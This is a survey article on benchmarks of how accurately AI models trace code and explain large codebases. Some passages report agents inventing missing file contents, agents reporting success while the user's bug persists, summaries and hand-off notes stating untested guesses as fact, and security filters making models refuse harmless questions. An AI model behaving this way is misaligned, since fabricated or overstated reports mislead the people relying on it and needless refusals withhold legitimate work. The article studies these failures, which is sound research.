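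Some of the new inputs made the functions raise exceptions. With the original prompt, which doesn't mention exceptions, GPT-5.2 identified the right exception in 15% of these cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 49%. When the prompt included one example and an instruction to consider exceptions, the figures rose to 81% and 98%. Most of the misses therefore happened because the models didn't consider that the function might fail, even though they could predict the exception. The same could happen when someone asks an agent what `ship` returns, since the question implies that it returns something.

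Across all 14 models, most of them small, accuracy fell from 59% on runs with at most one decision to 34% on runs with more than 27 decisions. A decision here is one evaluation of a condition or one step of a loop. Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline.

### Recognising the method but missing a detail

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of human-written contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. It counted two solutions as equivalent if both had passed the contest's tests, and as different if only one had. When the two solutions were in different languages, OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the nine, correctly judged 81% to 85% of the equivalent pairs and 87% to 93% of the different ones. A small Mistral model got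 every equivalent pair right but only about 1% of the different ones, because it nearly always answered "equivalent".

Harder problems led to more false matches. Among pairs in the same language, o4-mini accepted 5.5% of the different solutions as equivalent on the easiest problems and 33% on the hardest.

Sun and colleagues then ran o4-mini three times on each of 900 pairs of programs and examined 81 that it got wrong at least twice. It answered nine of these correctly when asked to reason step by step. Of the other 72, 55 were real mistakes. In the largest group, 21 cases, o4-mini identified the general method but missed a detail of the execution. In one such pair, both programs collected prime divisors. One divided each factor out of the number as it went, while the other left the number unchanged, so they could collect different divisors. The model identified the shared method and called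 the programs equivalent.

In the remaining 17 cases, o4-mini's answer was defensible and the label was faulty. Usually the contest problem allowed several correct answers, so two solutions could both pass and still give different outputs. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can always decide whether two programs agree on every input, and a finite set of tests can only approximate the answer. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, both solved 19 of the 81 cases that o4-mini had missed. All three models missed 24, some of which may also have had faulty labels.

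A model can also miss a detail because it assumes a symbol has its usual meaning. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave models a program in a small C-like language, together with the language's formal rules. The model had to predict whether the program would run successfully and, if not, name the rule it broke, such as the one against dividing by zero.

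The best model, a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was right 99% of the time on short programs adapted from code written by people. It scored 89% on machine-generated programs, which were typically almost 800 lines long. When the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction, its accuracy fell to 77% on the short programs and 58% on the long ones. When they replaced the familiar symbols with unfamiliar ones, it still scored 98% on the short programs. So this model could apply the supplied rules, but less reliably when they conflicted with what it had learned in training. Most of the other models did even worse with unfamiliar symbols than with swapped ones. All the models were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, so little can be concluded from these results about the strongest current systems.

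Models sometimes explain what code was meant to do even though it can't run. Python checks the grammar of a whole file before it runs the first line, so one wrong character can stop the whole program from running. *PyMETA* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) records the first problem that appeared when each of 48,646 student programs was run. In one program, a colon from a Chinese keyboard prevented Python from reading the file. A model ignored the colon, discussed the order of the conditions in a leap-year calculation, and reported a logic error, which is a mistake that lets a program run but makes it give wrong results.

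The earlier models GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly reported a logic error at average rates of 18% to 93%. With the same prompt, the newer models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so at rates of only 4% to 10%. Three of these four newer models finished training after the dataset became public, so they may have seen some of the answers.

The tendency partly returned when models could list several errors. Experts had repaired and rerun a selection of difficult submissions and found no logic error in 45 of them. The four newer models listed a logic error in 47% to 58% of these 45, nearly always after listing a different error. Their instructions were to imagine repairing the visible errors and then check whether anything was still wrong, which may have encouraged them to report another error.

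### Values that depend on several files

In a real project, the value of a variable often depends on code in several files. Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, built a benchmark called RepoReason from seven Python projects. They took checks from the projects' tests, such as a check that a cache holds five items, changed the inputs so that the published answers no longer applied, and hid the new values. Agents had to work out each hidden value by searching and reading the project, without running it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 67% of the 2,492 hidden values and 47% of those classed as hard. GPT-5.2 found 57% overall and 31% of the hard ones.

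Li and colleagues also measured what each value depended on. Accuracy dropped when the relevant functions came to more than about 600 lines, or when the value took more than about 100 steps to compute. The number of separate inputs mattered most. With more than 20 inputs, most models were right less than 40% of the time, although Claude did better. In one failure, an agent had to list the routes of at most two links through a network. It understood the network and traced the routes, but ignored the limit and included routes with three or four links. The lower accuracy with more inputs fits the idea that coupling makes code harder to explain, since each input is another fact from elsewhere that the model has to get right. But the correlation between the number of inputs and accuracy was never stronger than −0.23, so the number of inputs only weakly predicts whether a model will get a particular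 question right.

Models can mispredict what code does even when they have the right files. In the similarly named benchmark *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models exactly the files that a test used. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 69% of the hidden values, and 65% after the researchers changed the inputs. All seven models in the study are now old.

*Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi et al., 2026) tested newer models on 480 questions about 12 Python projects. The typical question was about a run that executed 192 different lines of the project, many of them repeatedly, for a total of nearly 4,000 line executions. The models could read any file but could not run anything. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 38% of the questions correctly. It was right on 81% of questions about whether some property held throughout a set of runs, 26% of questions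 about the path of a single test through several functions, and 7% of questions about which assignment had supplied each value in a single test.

One missing item in a long list made the whole answer wrong. But Taherkhani and colleagues examined 299 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and judged 93% substantially wrong, not just badly formatted or slightly off. In one case, the correct answer had 44 pairs of assignments and uses, and the model listed 260, many from functions outside the question's scope.

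A project's total size was a poor guide to how hard its questions were. GPT-5.4 answered 26% of the questions correctly for SymPy, the largest project at about 760,000 lines. It answered 17% correctly for python-control, the smallest at about 71,000 lines, and 65% for cfn-lint, which has 160,000 lines. The questions differed between projects, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size, but it gives no sign that a larger codebase makes individual questions about behaviour harder.

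### When an agent can run the code

The models in these experiments could not run the code, but a coding agent usually can. It could call `ship` and see the result without tracing anything. Taherkhani and colleagues argue that tracing still matters, because a project may depend on an outside service that is unavailable, or its code may be unsafe to run. A run also shows only what happens for the chosen input, and an agent is unlikely to try `ship([4, "3"])` unless it suspects that an order could contain text.

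Better tracing doesn't necessarily make a model better at repairing software. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Meta added execution records to the training of a small version of CWM. Its score for predicting outputs on CRUXEval rose from 45% to 74%. But after further training, it scored 18.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the SWE-bench repair tasks, compared with 18.6% without the records.

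## How accurate explanations of whole codebases are

Programmers usually ask how a feature works, where to change it, or why it fails on one computer but not another, and seldom need to know the value of one variable at one moment. The answer to such a question may depend on a dozen files and a configuration setting. Several research groups have asked models these questions and graded the answers, which is harder than grading a predicted output.

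### Five hundred questions from developers

Many projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, have a discussion board where users ask for help. Yang and colleagues collected 5,233 answered threads from these boards for their benchmark, RepoProbe. They chose these threads over bug reports because bug reports often include an error message that names the faulty file, which lets a model find the file without understanding the rest of the code. They used only projects created since January 2024 to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answers in training.

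Filtering left 500 questions about 50 codebases in 15 programming languages. The codebases averaged about 1,200 files and 380,000 lines. In the last round, human reviewers discarded more than half of the questions they inspected, mostly because a model could answer them without really understanding the codebase. The scores therefore measure performance on hard questions, and models probably make fewer errors on everyday ones.

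Twenty models answered the questions, all in Claude Code, which let them search and read the files. Each answer could earn ten points. Nine were for including facts from a reference answer that the project's developers had accepted, and were divided among one to four checklist items. The tenth was for clarity and organisation, and an answer lost it if it had an incoherent structure or severe hallucinations. The table shows seven of the models, with all figures in percent.

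| Model | Overall score | Facts | Clarity | Perfect answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 60.3 | 84.7 | 26.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.1 | 60.2 | 79.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 57.6 | 85.6 | 24.2 |
| GLM-5 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 72.2 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.1 | 52.2 | 70.9 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.9 | 51.3 | 68.7 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.3 | 26.1 | 39.3 | 5.6 |

GPT-5.2 had the best overall score of the twenty models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the largest number of perfect answers, but nearly three quarters of its answers missed at least one checklist item or got it wrong. GPT-5.4, though newer than GPT-5.2, did slightly worse.

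All twenty models scored higher for clarity than for facts, and Yang and colleagues conclude that fluent explanations can hide a lack of correct content. But clarity is a single yes-or-no point that most answers can easily earn, while the facts score averages partial credit over harder items. GPT-5.2 lost the clarity point on 15% of its answers. Some of those may have lost it for severe hallucinations, but the paper doesn't report how many.

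### What was wrong with the low-scoring answers

Yang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to sort three other models' low-scoring answers, those below 60%, by type of failure. The table shows the percentage of each model's low-scoring answers that fell into each type.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misreading of code that the model had found | 29.2 | 43.0 | 26.0 | 32.7 |
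| Shallow or incomplete explanation | 38.5 | 21.0 | 25.0 | 28.2 |
| Relevant files not found | 17.7 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| Proposed edits instead of an explanation | 10.4 | 13.0 | 24.0 | 15.8 |
| Invented reference | 3.1 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.7 |

Made-up functions and packages, which people often picture as hallucination, were the rarest failure here. Misreadings were about nine times as common. This is plausible for a model that can search the codebase, because it can look up real names and has little need to guess them. A tool that checked whether every file and function in an explanation exists would have caught only about one in 27 of these answers.

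These percentages don't give the rate of misreadings in all answers. An answer that scored 70% may also contain a misreading, and an answer with several faults received only one label. Yang and colleagues checked by hand only the answers that Gemini 3 Flash had labelled as proposing edits, so the split between shallow explanations and misreadings may depend on the model that sorted them. But only a large sorting error would make invented references the main problem.

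### A question about log files

One of the questions came from a user of adk-python, a toolkit for building agents. The user asked whether it was possible to add a setting for where the program saves its logs, because it crashed on Windows with error 1314 when it tried to create a symbolic link. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another file, and creating one on Windows can require a special permission.

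GPT-5.2 replied that such a setting was possible and wrote a long plan for it, with a new command-line option and changes to `cli_tools_click.py`. The plan would have moved the logs, but the program would still have crashed with the same error when it tried to create the symlink in the new place. The project maintainer's answer was to replace `os.symlink`, which creates the link, with `shutil.copy2`, which copies the file and needs no special permission. GPT-5.2 received none of the four points for finding the cause and fixing it.

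Yang and colleagues call this failure edit bias, a tendency to propose changes to code before understanding it. The term fits this case only loosely, since the maintainer also proposed a change. GPT-5.2 erred by answering the literal question and ignoring the crash that had prompted it.

As with an omission, checking each sentence separately would not expose the problem. Running the code might not expose it either because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a test that checks only whether the new setting exists would pass. An agent could therefore build the feature, test it and report success while the user's program still crashed.

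### One overall mark or a checklist

A test can't check an explanation the way it checks a function's output, because two correct explanations may share almost no words. Researchers therefore often have a model grade explanations. Yang and colleagues compared two grading methods, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, the model compared each answer with the accepted one and scored it on five general qualities. In the second, it scored each item on the checklist, and had to write its reasons before choosing from the scores allowed for that item. They ran each method five times. The range in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest results, in percentage points.

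| Model | Overall mark | Range | Checklist score | Range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.3% | 6.9 | 76.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.4% | 8.3 | 71.8% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 7.8 | 65.6% | 5.2 |

Both methods ranked the three models in the same order, but the overall marks were 14 to 17 points higher. (GPT-5.2's 76.3% is also well above its 62.7% on all 500 questions, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

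Two answers show how overall marks can go wrong. In one run, the grader treated a claim in an answer about a project called Pulse as contradicting the accepted answer and gave 50%. In another, it treated the same claim as a useful addition and gave 90%. With the checklist, the grader found in all five runs that the answer left out the second of two solutions. An answer about adk-python got 80% in two runs, but the grader criticised it for too little detail in one and too much in the other. The checklist score was 30%, because the answer gave an incomplete file path and didn't explain how the program stored the data.

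The checklist is more consistent, but its grades can still be wrong. If a checklist omits an important fact, every run will omit it too. The accepted answer on a discussion board solved somebody's problem, but it may not be complete or the best one. For example, the maintainer's fix for the symlink crash has a drawback, because a copy of a log doesn't include anything the program writes later, while a link always leads to the current contents. A model that suggested a better fix could lose points for departing from the accepted one. But an answer that makes a false statement about something outside the checklist can lose at most the clarity point.

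Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the checklists it used for grading. Yang and colleagues therefore left it out of the comparison, but three other Claude models took part, and a grader may favour answers that resemble its own. Any such bias wasn't large enough to put a Claude model first. More fundamentally, the study didn't measure how well the grader agreed with human experts, only how well it agreed with itself.

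### Fifteen questions graded by people

For RubberDuckBench, Mohammed and colleagues avoided this gap by grading every answer themselves. They took 15 questions, five each for Java, Python and C++, from comments programmers made while reviewing each other's changes. They wrote small programs to confirm the correct answers and spent an average of 12 working hours on the grading rules for each question. Three of them graded all the answers independently. Their agreement was 0.991 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.709 when they tried a model as the grader. In some cases the model's grades were off by more than 20%.

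One question was whether it mattered if a C++ program used `at` or square brackets to look up values in a map, which is much like a Python dictionary. If the key is missing, `at` raises an exception, whereas square brackets add a new entry. The lookup was in a function declared not to change any data, so the compiler would have rejected square brackets there. The program also never looked up a missing key. An answer lost two of its seven points if it presented missing keys as an important concern in this program. Such an answer is right about C++ but wrong about the program. The claim about fresh copies in the shop example was similarly wrong about what callers received, although it was right about the function's two lines.

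Mohammed and colleagues put the questions to 20 models, most of them from 2025, without a coding harness. The average score was 60%, and the best model, Grok 4, got 69%. On average, 58.3% of a model's answers contained at least one false statement. OpenAI's o3, one of the better models, made false statements in 10 of its 15 answers. Models with fewer false statements usually scored no better overall, because they left more out. Grok 4 was the exception, with false statements in only six answers. No model answered more than two questions perfectly in all three attempts.

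The 58.3% here and the 3.7% in RepoProbe don't conflict, because they measure hallucination differently. Mohammed and colleagues counted answers with any false statement, including misreadings, as a share of all answers. Yang and colleagues counted only answers with invented references, as a share of low-scoring answers.

The study asked only 15 questions, so one unusual question can shift a score by several points. Grok 4's lead over the next dozen models was not statistically significant, and the models are now old. The comparison between graders is the study's more lasting contribution, since most larger benchmarks use a model to grade answers. Models did better on questions about library functions (64%) than on questions about how the project's own code behaved (55%). Libraries have public documentation and many users, so models were probably trained on text about them.

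### Reading the code or remembering it

A model may answer a question about a famous project from memory rather than from its files. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Code-QA-Bench* by asking the same questions about ten well-known Python projects, including the web framework Django, under three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the question. In the second, it could also search the codebase, with all comments and documentation removed. In the third, it could search the full codebase, comments and documentation included.

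The researchers had an agent explore the code, write reference answers, and then derive a question from each answer. This produced 528 questions answerable from the code alone. Another 100 questions had reference answers that came from the documentation. The table gives the average score of four models, where 1 is perfect.

| Questions | No codebase | Code without documentation | Code with documentation |
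|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 528 based on the code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
| 100 based on the documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

The models could earn half the marks or more without seeing any files. Access to the code raised scores far more than documentation did, even on the questions based on documentation. On the first set, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with the documentation than without it (0.755 compared with 0.772). Zhang and colleagues suspect that it used some of its limited steps on files that didn't contain the answer. The code without documentation still had its original names, which can reveal a lot about its purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how much the models learned from the code's statements and how much they guessed from the names.

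The two tests differ in ways that favour the scores of about 0.86 in Code-QA-Bench over the 60% in RepoProbe. A third of the Code-QA-Bench score is for mentioning specific files and functions, and models with access to the code got nearly all of those points. An agent with the same search tools had already found the answers to all 528 code questions, so the test excludes questions too hard for such an agent. Zhang and colleagues did not have people check the reference answers, and an automatic check found at least minor discrepancies in 61.6% of them.

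In *SWE-QA-Pro*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed questions that models could answer from memory. They chose 26 less familiar Python projects, asked three models each question without the code, and dropped the questions that the models answered well. People checked and corrected the reference answers to the remaining 260. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correctness score on these questions rose from 3.3 to 7.3 out of 10 when it could search the files.

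When GPT-4.1 was given the code, its correctness score doubled from 3.4 to 6.9, but its clarity score hardly changed, from 9.2 to 9.1, so it wrote just as clearly when it was guessing. This is better evidence than RepoProbe's clarity column that readers can't judge whether an explanation is correct by how well it reads, because the same grader marked correctness and clarity on the same scale.

Scores on famous projects may overstate how well a model explains code, because it may have seen those projects in training. This matters for the proposed limit on size, since an agent that builds a new program has to explain code that no model saw in training. *SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found a modest sign of this effect. Its 720 questions cover 15 Python projects, 12 from SWE-bench and three from a newer collection. Six models averaged 68.6 out of 100 on the SWE-bench projects and 65.0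 on the other three, where less material may have leaked into their training. The best result on the whole set was 70.8, by GPT-5.1 in the OpenHands harness. The same model scored 61.4 without being given any code, although that total includes marks for clarity and relevance, which a model can earn without knowing the answer.

### Which questions and codebases are hardest

Three of these benchmarks sort their questions into what, why, where and how questions. The table shows the average scores of models that could read the code. The SWE-QA averages are for models using the OpenHands harness, the SWE-QA-Pro averages are for the five proprietary models, and the Code-QA-Bench averages cover the 528 code questions without documentation. The last column gives the Code-QA-Bench scores from memory alone. SWE-QA-Pro's scores are out of 50 and the others are out of 100.

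| Question | SWE-QA | SWE-QA-Pro | Code-QA-Bench | Code-QA-Bench, from memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| What | 65.8 | 36.9 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| Why | 69.8 | 36.8 | 83.7 | 53.6 |
| Where | 66.8 | 40.0 | 86.3 | 47.9 |
| How | 69.1 | 38.1 | 86.9 | 50.0 |

"Why" questions were the easiest in SWE-QA and the hardest in the other two, though in SWE-QA-Pro "what" questions were practically as hard. Memory may explain this. The last column shows that models answer "why" questions from memory better than other types, perhaps because people publicly discuss the reasons for a famous project's design. SWE-QA mostly uses famous projects and keeps questions that models can answer from memory, while Lyu and colleagues removed them. This explanation doesn't fit all the results, because Code-QA-Bench also uses famous projects. The benchmarks also used different models and graders, and the differences between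 question types are small.

The "why" category is also broad. In SWE-QA-Pro, questions about why developers chose a design scored 38.5, slightly above the overall average for the five models. Questions about performance, such as why one approach is faster than another, scored only 35.4, which lowered the category's average. Questions about where the code defines or uses a particular name scored highest, at 41.7, and a text search can answer many of them.

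The proposed limit depends more on whether explanations get worse as codebases grow, and there is little evidence about that. Yang and colleagues don't break down their scores by size, but nine projects appear in both SWE-QA and Code-QA-Bench, so the scores from the first can be roughly compared with the file counts from the second. The models averaged 64.9 on the three largest projects, Django, pylint and SymPy, which have between about 1,600 and 2,900 Python files. They averaged 69.5 on four projects with roughly 770 to 1,000 files, and 67.9 on the two smallest, which have about 250 files each. The largest codebases had the lowest average score, but scores didn't fall steadily with size, and nine projects are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between them.

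How a project's parts depend on each other also seems to matter. Lyu and colleagues' lowest project average was 34.0 out of 50, for jsonargparse, a library that reads settings from the command line and from files. The highest was 42.5, for docker-py, which lets Python programs control Docker. They attribute low scores on projects like jsonargparse to behaviour that emerges only from several files together, as settings pass from one to another. Projects whose logic stays in one place were easier. Peng and colleagues list size, plug-in systems and unusual designs among the likely reasons for pylint's low score. These are interpretations rather than experimental findings, but they fit the idea that dependencies between parts make code harder to explain than length does.

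### Scores of newer models

The models in these five benchmarks came out before the summer of 2026. *SWE Atlas* (2026), by Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, provides more recent scores and uses a stricter standard. Professional software engineers wrote 124 questions about large open-source projects and, for each question, listed the statements a correct answer must contain. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item on its list, which has ten or more on average. Agents can run the software as well as read it. In one question, a user of k6, a program that tests how websites handle heavy traffic, suspects a bug because the measured connection time drops to zero after the first request. A correct answer must explain, among other things, that k6 is reusing the first connection.

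The table shows results from Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *SWE Atlas*. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex. The margin of error is about five percentage points.

| Model | Questions answered completely |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% |

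Claude Opus 4.6 was among the best models in RepoProbe, and here Claude Opus 5 gave nearly twice as many complete answers as Opus 4.6. Some of the gain may come from a higher reasoning setting, but it is large enough to suggest that current models can do better than RepoProbe's 60%. The scores of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra may also be too low. Scale Labs flags them because security filters can make such models refuse harmless questions, and a refusal counts as a failure.

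An answer could fail this test without containing anything false. One question was why some replies sent through SimpleLogin, a service that forwards email through aliases, reached the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started the software, created two contacts with the same reply address, and sent test messages that reproduced the fault. It explained the cause correctly but failed because the list also required trying the case in which no contact matched the address, and it never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and never reproduced the fault.

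Raghavendra and colleagues had a model classify the failures of the strongest systems in their paper. The most common problem was missing information for GPT models and a lack of evidence from running the software for Claude models, at 46%. In RepoProbe, where most questions called for an explanation of how the software works, misreadings were the most common error. The ranking of errors therefore depends on the type of question and on whether the agent can run the program.

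A model may also answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Across all of SWE Atlas, which includes tasks on writing tests and reorganising code, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 43.5% of attempts but on all three attempts for only 29.2% of tasks. According to Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete*, models are two to three times as likely to succeed at least once in three attempts as to succeed every time. Some failures therefore don't come from a fixed inability to understand the code, and an agent that explains the same code twice during a long project may be right one time and wrong the other.

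## What an agent sees and remembers of a large codebase

An agent that changes a large codebase has usually read only a small part of it. Its context window limits how much it can see at once. During a long task, the agent also loses some of what it has read, and what remains may be its own description of the code instead of the code itself.

### How much code fits in the window

The number of tokens in a line of code depends on the language, the programmer's style and the model. The line `return price * (1 + settings["tax"])` takes about a dozen and a blank line takes hardly any, so ten is a reasonable working average. Published figures differ widely. Salesforce's *Beyond 100K Tokens* equates one million tokens with about 300,000 lines, or 3.3 tokens a line. *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the research behind that article, describes projects of at most 41,000 lines that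 fill up to a million tokens, which would be about 24 a line.

| Size of codebase | At 3.3 tokens a line | At 10 | At 24 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7,000 lines | 23,000 | 70,000 | 168,000 |
| 380,000 lines | 1.3 million | 3.8 million | 9.1 million |

In July 2026, *ChainSWE* (2026) listed context windows of one million tokens for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At all three rates, a program of 7,000 lines fits in such a window, but the average RepoProbe codebase, with 380,000 lines, is too large.

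The code also shares the window with instructions, command output and the model's own text. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), the model Qwen3-Coder-Next used an average of 8 million tokens over 154 turns to solve one programming problem. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, so the total presumably counts text again each time the harness resends it.

Many changes require an agent to read very little of the codebase. *REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of its successful bug repairs on SWE-bench Verified, and at most three in 88.0%. For such tasks, finding the right file matters more than fitting the whole codebase into the context window.

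### From the first search to the next session

Suppose the shop program has grown until functions in ninety files call `load_settings`, and an agent has to add invoices for charities. At each stage of the work, the agent can lose information and draw a false conclusion.

1. The agent searches for `def load_settings`. The search returns that line but not the `@cache` above it, so the function appears to build a new dictionary on every call.
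2. It opens five of the ninety files. If none of the five alters the dictionary, it may conclude that no caller does.
3. It infers what the other files do from their names. A function called `preview_tax` sounds harmless, but it may set a temporary tax rate in the shared dictionary.
4. It edits a file. The conversation still contains the text of the file from before the edit, and the agent may later rely on that old version.
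5. The conversation approaches the limit of the window, and the harness replaces most of it with a summary. "Probably returns a new dictionary" can become "returns a new dictionary", and the code that would expose the mistake is no longer in the context.
6. The agent leaves a note for later work: "Callers can safely modify the result of `load_settings`." The note doesn't mention that the agent never tested this.
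7. A new session starts with the note but without the conversation. Nothing in the context now shows that the claim began as a guess from one line of search results.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence debt as the number of facts that an edit depends on but that are neither in the agent's context nor learned by the model in training. To measure its effect, the researchers built tasks with 32 tests and eight secret values, each needed to pass a different four of the tests. Agents that had all eight values passed every test. When two, four, six or eight values were withheld, the typical agent passed 24, 16, 8 or 0 tests, so it failed only the tests that needed a missing value. However, the tasks were designed so that their eight parts were independent, which the parts of a real program often aren't.

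The agents responded very differently to missing facts. With all eight values withheld, Claude Opus reported in all eight runs that it could not proceed. Claude Sonnet did so in two of eight, and GPT-5 in Codex CLI in none. Claude Haiku created the missing files in three of its eight runs and made up their contents. Not every agent invents facts to fill gaps, so choosing a different model can prevent much of this.

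### Whether a longer input makes a model less reliable

A fact can be in a model's context window and still have no effect on the answer. Context rot is a decline in a model's performance as its input grows. The evidence for context rot in code tasks is mixed, and much of it comes from older models.

*Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (2026) reports that LongCodeOCR, a system that shows code to a model as images, answered 80.3% of questions correctly when the code was 64,000 tokens long and 72.0% when it was one million. In RepoReasoner, Wang and colleagues increased the code given to models from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. One small model's accuracy at predicting outputs rose from 36.0% to 40.3%, a related model's fell from 40.4% to 37.8%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly. The extra code contained the answer in some cases but was only a distraction in others.

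Mohammadi and colleagues placed a required fact up to 128,000 characters away from the point where the agent needed it and found that distance had no effect on success. In another experiment, they stated sixteen rules once and then assigned up to 96 unrelated tasks. The agent still followed every rule after about 140,000 tokens. These facts were explicit and easy to recognise, and the agents succeeded nearly every time, so the experiments could have missed a small decline.

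Irrelevant material hurt performance more when agents couldn't avoid it. Claude Code completed a migration, which means converting a program to a new version of a library, in two of three runs. When the researchers added irrelevant code to the files it had to edit, it succeeded in only one of six runs. Adding separate documents, which it could skip, made no difference. These are very few runs, but they suggest that the total number of tokens matters less than how much a model has to sort through to find the relevant ones.

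### Scores that stay flat as codebases grow

LoCoBench-Agent tests the effect of size more directly. Qiu and colleagues took 8,000 tasks from 1,000 projects in ten programming languages and sorted them into four size levels, the smallest covering 10,000–100,000 tokens and the largest 500,000–1,000,000. The tasks included investigating bugs, adding features and reorganising code across files. An agent usually started with only the project's introduction and a list of its files. It could then search, read and edit for up to 50 turns, while the harness compressed older material.

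The six models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 0.71 and 0.75 out of 1 for comprehension at every level. Several did slightly better on the largest projects than on the smallest. Qiu and colleagues suggest that large projects have clearer documentation and module boundaries, and that agents explore them more systematically.

This result is evidence against a steady decline with size, but the comprehension score is a weak measure of understanding. One of its five parts multiplies the share of available tools that the agent used by the share of its tool calls that ran without error. Others cover naming style, readability and whether references to other files are valid. None of them depends on whether the finished program passes its tests, so an agent could misread `load_settings`, write tidy code based on that mistake and still score well.

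Memory retention was the lowest part of the score, at 0.32 to 0.37. It measures how consistently an agent refers to names from earlier turns and whether it stays on topic. Models with million-token windows did no better on it than models with 128,000 tokens. Qiu and colleagues conclude that how a system manages its context matters more than the size of the window. The study has no comparable score for a person, so it is hard to say how serious a score of 0.35 is.

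### Codebases altered to hide their structure

Li and colleagues took a different approach in RepoMirage, published in May 2026. They kept the bugs and tests of SWE-bench Verified but rearranged the code around each bug without changing its behaviour. They made three changes:

- They replaced each direct import, a line that names the file or package where a function comes from, with a chain of four intermediate files.
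- They moved the file that needed repair to a new name, put a small forwarding module in its old place, and added similar-looking decoy files nearby.
- They moved fixed values out of the code into separate data files.

An agent therefore had to combine information from several files that it could previously have read in one. The table shows the number of bugs repaired and the average number of files opened for six of the eight models.

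| Model | Repaired, original | Repaired, altered | Files, original | Files, altered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 63.2% | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 54.4% | 17.3 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 52.0% | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 49.0% | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 18.2% | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| Average of all eight | 66.8% | 49.8% | 4.8 | 13.2 |

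In a second set of tasks, agents had to work out the hidden structure. They restored a missing link in a chain of imports in 17% of cases, identified the file that the program used in 28%, and matched fixed values with their missing labels in 34%. When a repair required changes to several files, their success rate fell from 35% in the original codebases to 18% in the altered ones. The average over this second set was 25.3%, but comparing this with the original 66.8% is misleading because most of the tasks were new and may have been harder.

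According to their logs, the agents read more files but were less likely to start editing. To find out whether the agents lacked the files or failed to connect them, Li and colleagues gave them a short description of how the altered parts fitted together. With it, GPT-5's success rate at restoring import chains rose from 11% to 82%. Agents also did better when they explored the code, wrote a summary of its structure, and then made the change with that summary available.

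This fits the finding by Mohammadi and colleagues that an explicit fact is usable even at a distance. In RepoMirage, the difficulty was assembling the fact from several files. But programmers rarely route an import through four intermediate files or leave near-copies of a module beside the real one. The alterations also made the projects look less like the famous versions that models know from training, so lost familiarity may explain part of the drop. RepoMirage shows that tangled structure can make these agents fail, but it doesn't show how often ordinary codebases are that tangled.

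### What a summary leaves out and adds

When the conversation grows too long, most harnesses have a model summarise it and then continue from the summary. This process, called compaction, removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and what it keeps can vary from run to run. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

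A summary can also contain claims that were never in the conversation. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from agent systems and found that 21 include a request for decisions or next steps, so the model writing the summary has to interpret the task as well as record it. They then had another model check 26,881 summary entries against what the tools had returned. It found no support for 3.4% of the entries that recorded exact identifiers and 67.7% of the entries about unfinished work. These percentages are upper limits, because the checking model tended to miss support that existed.

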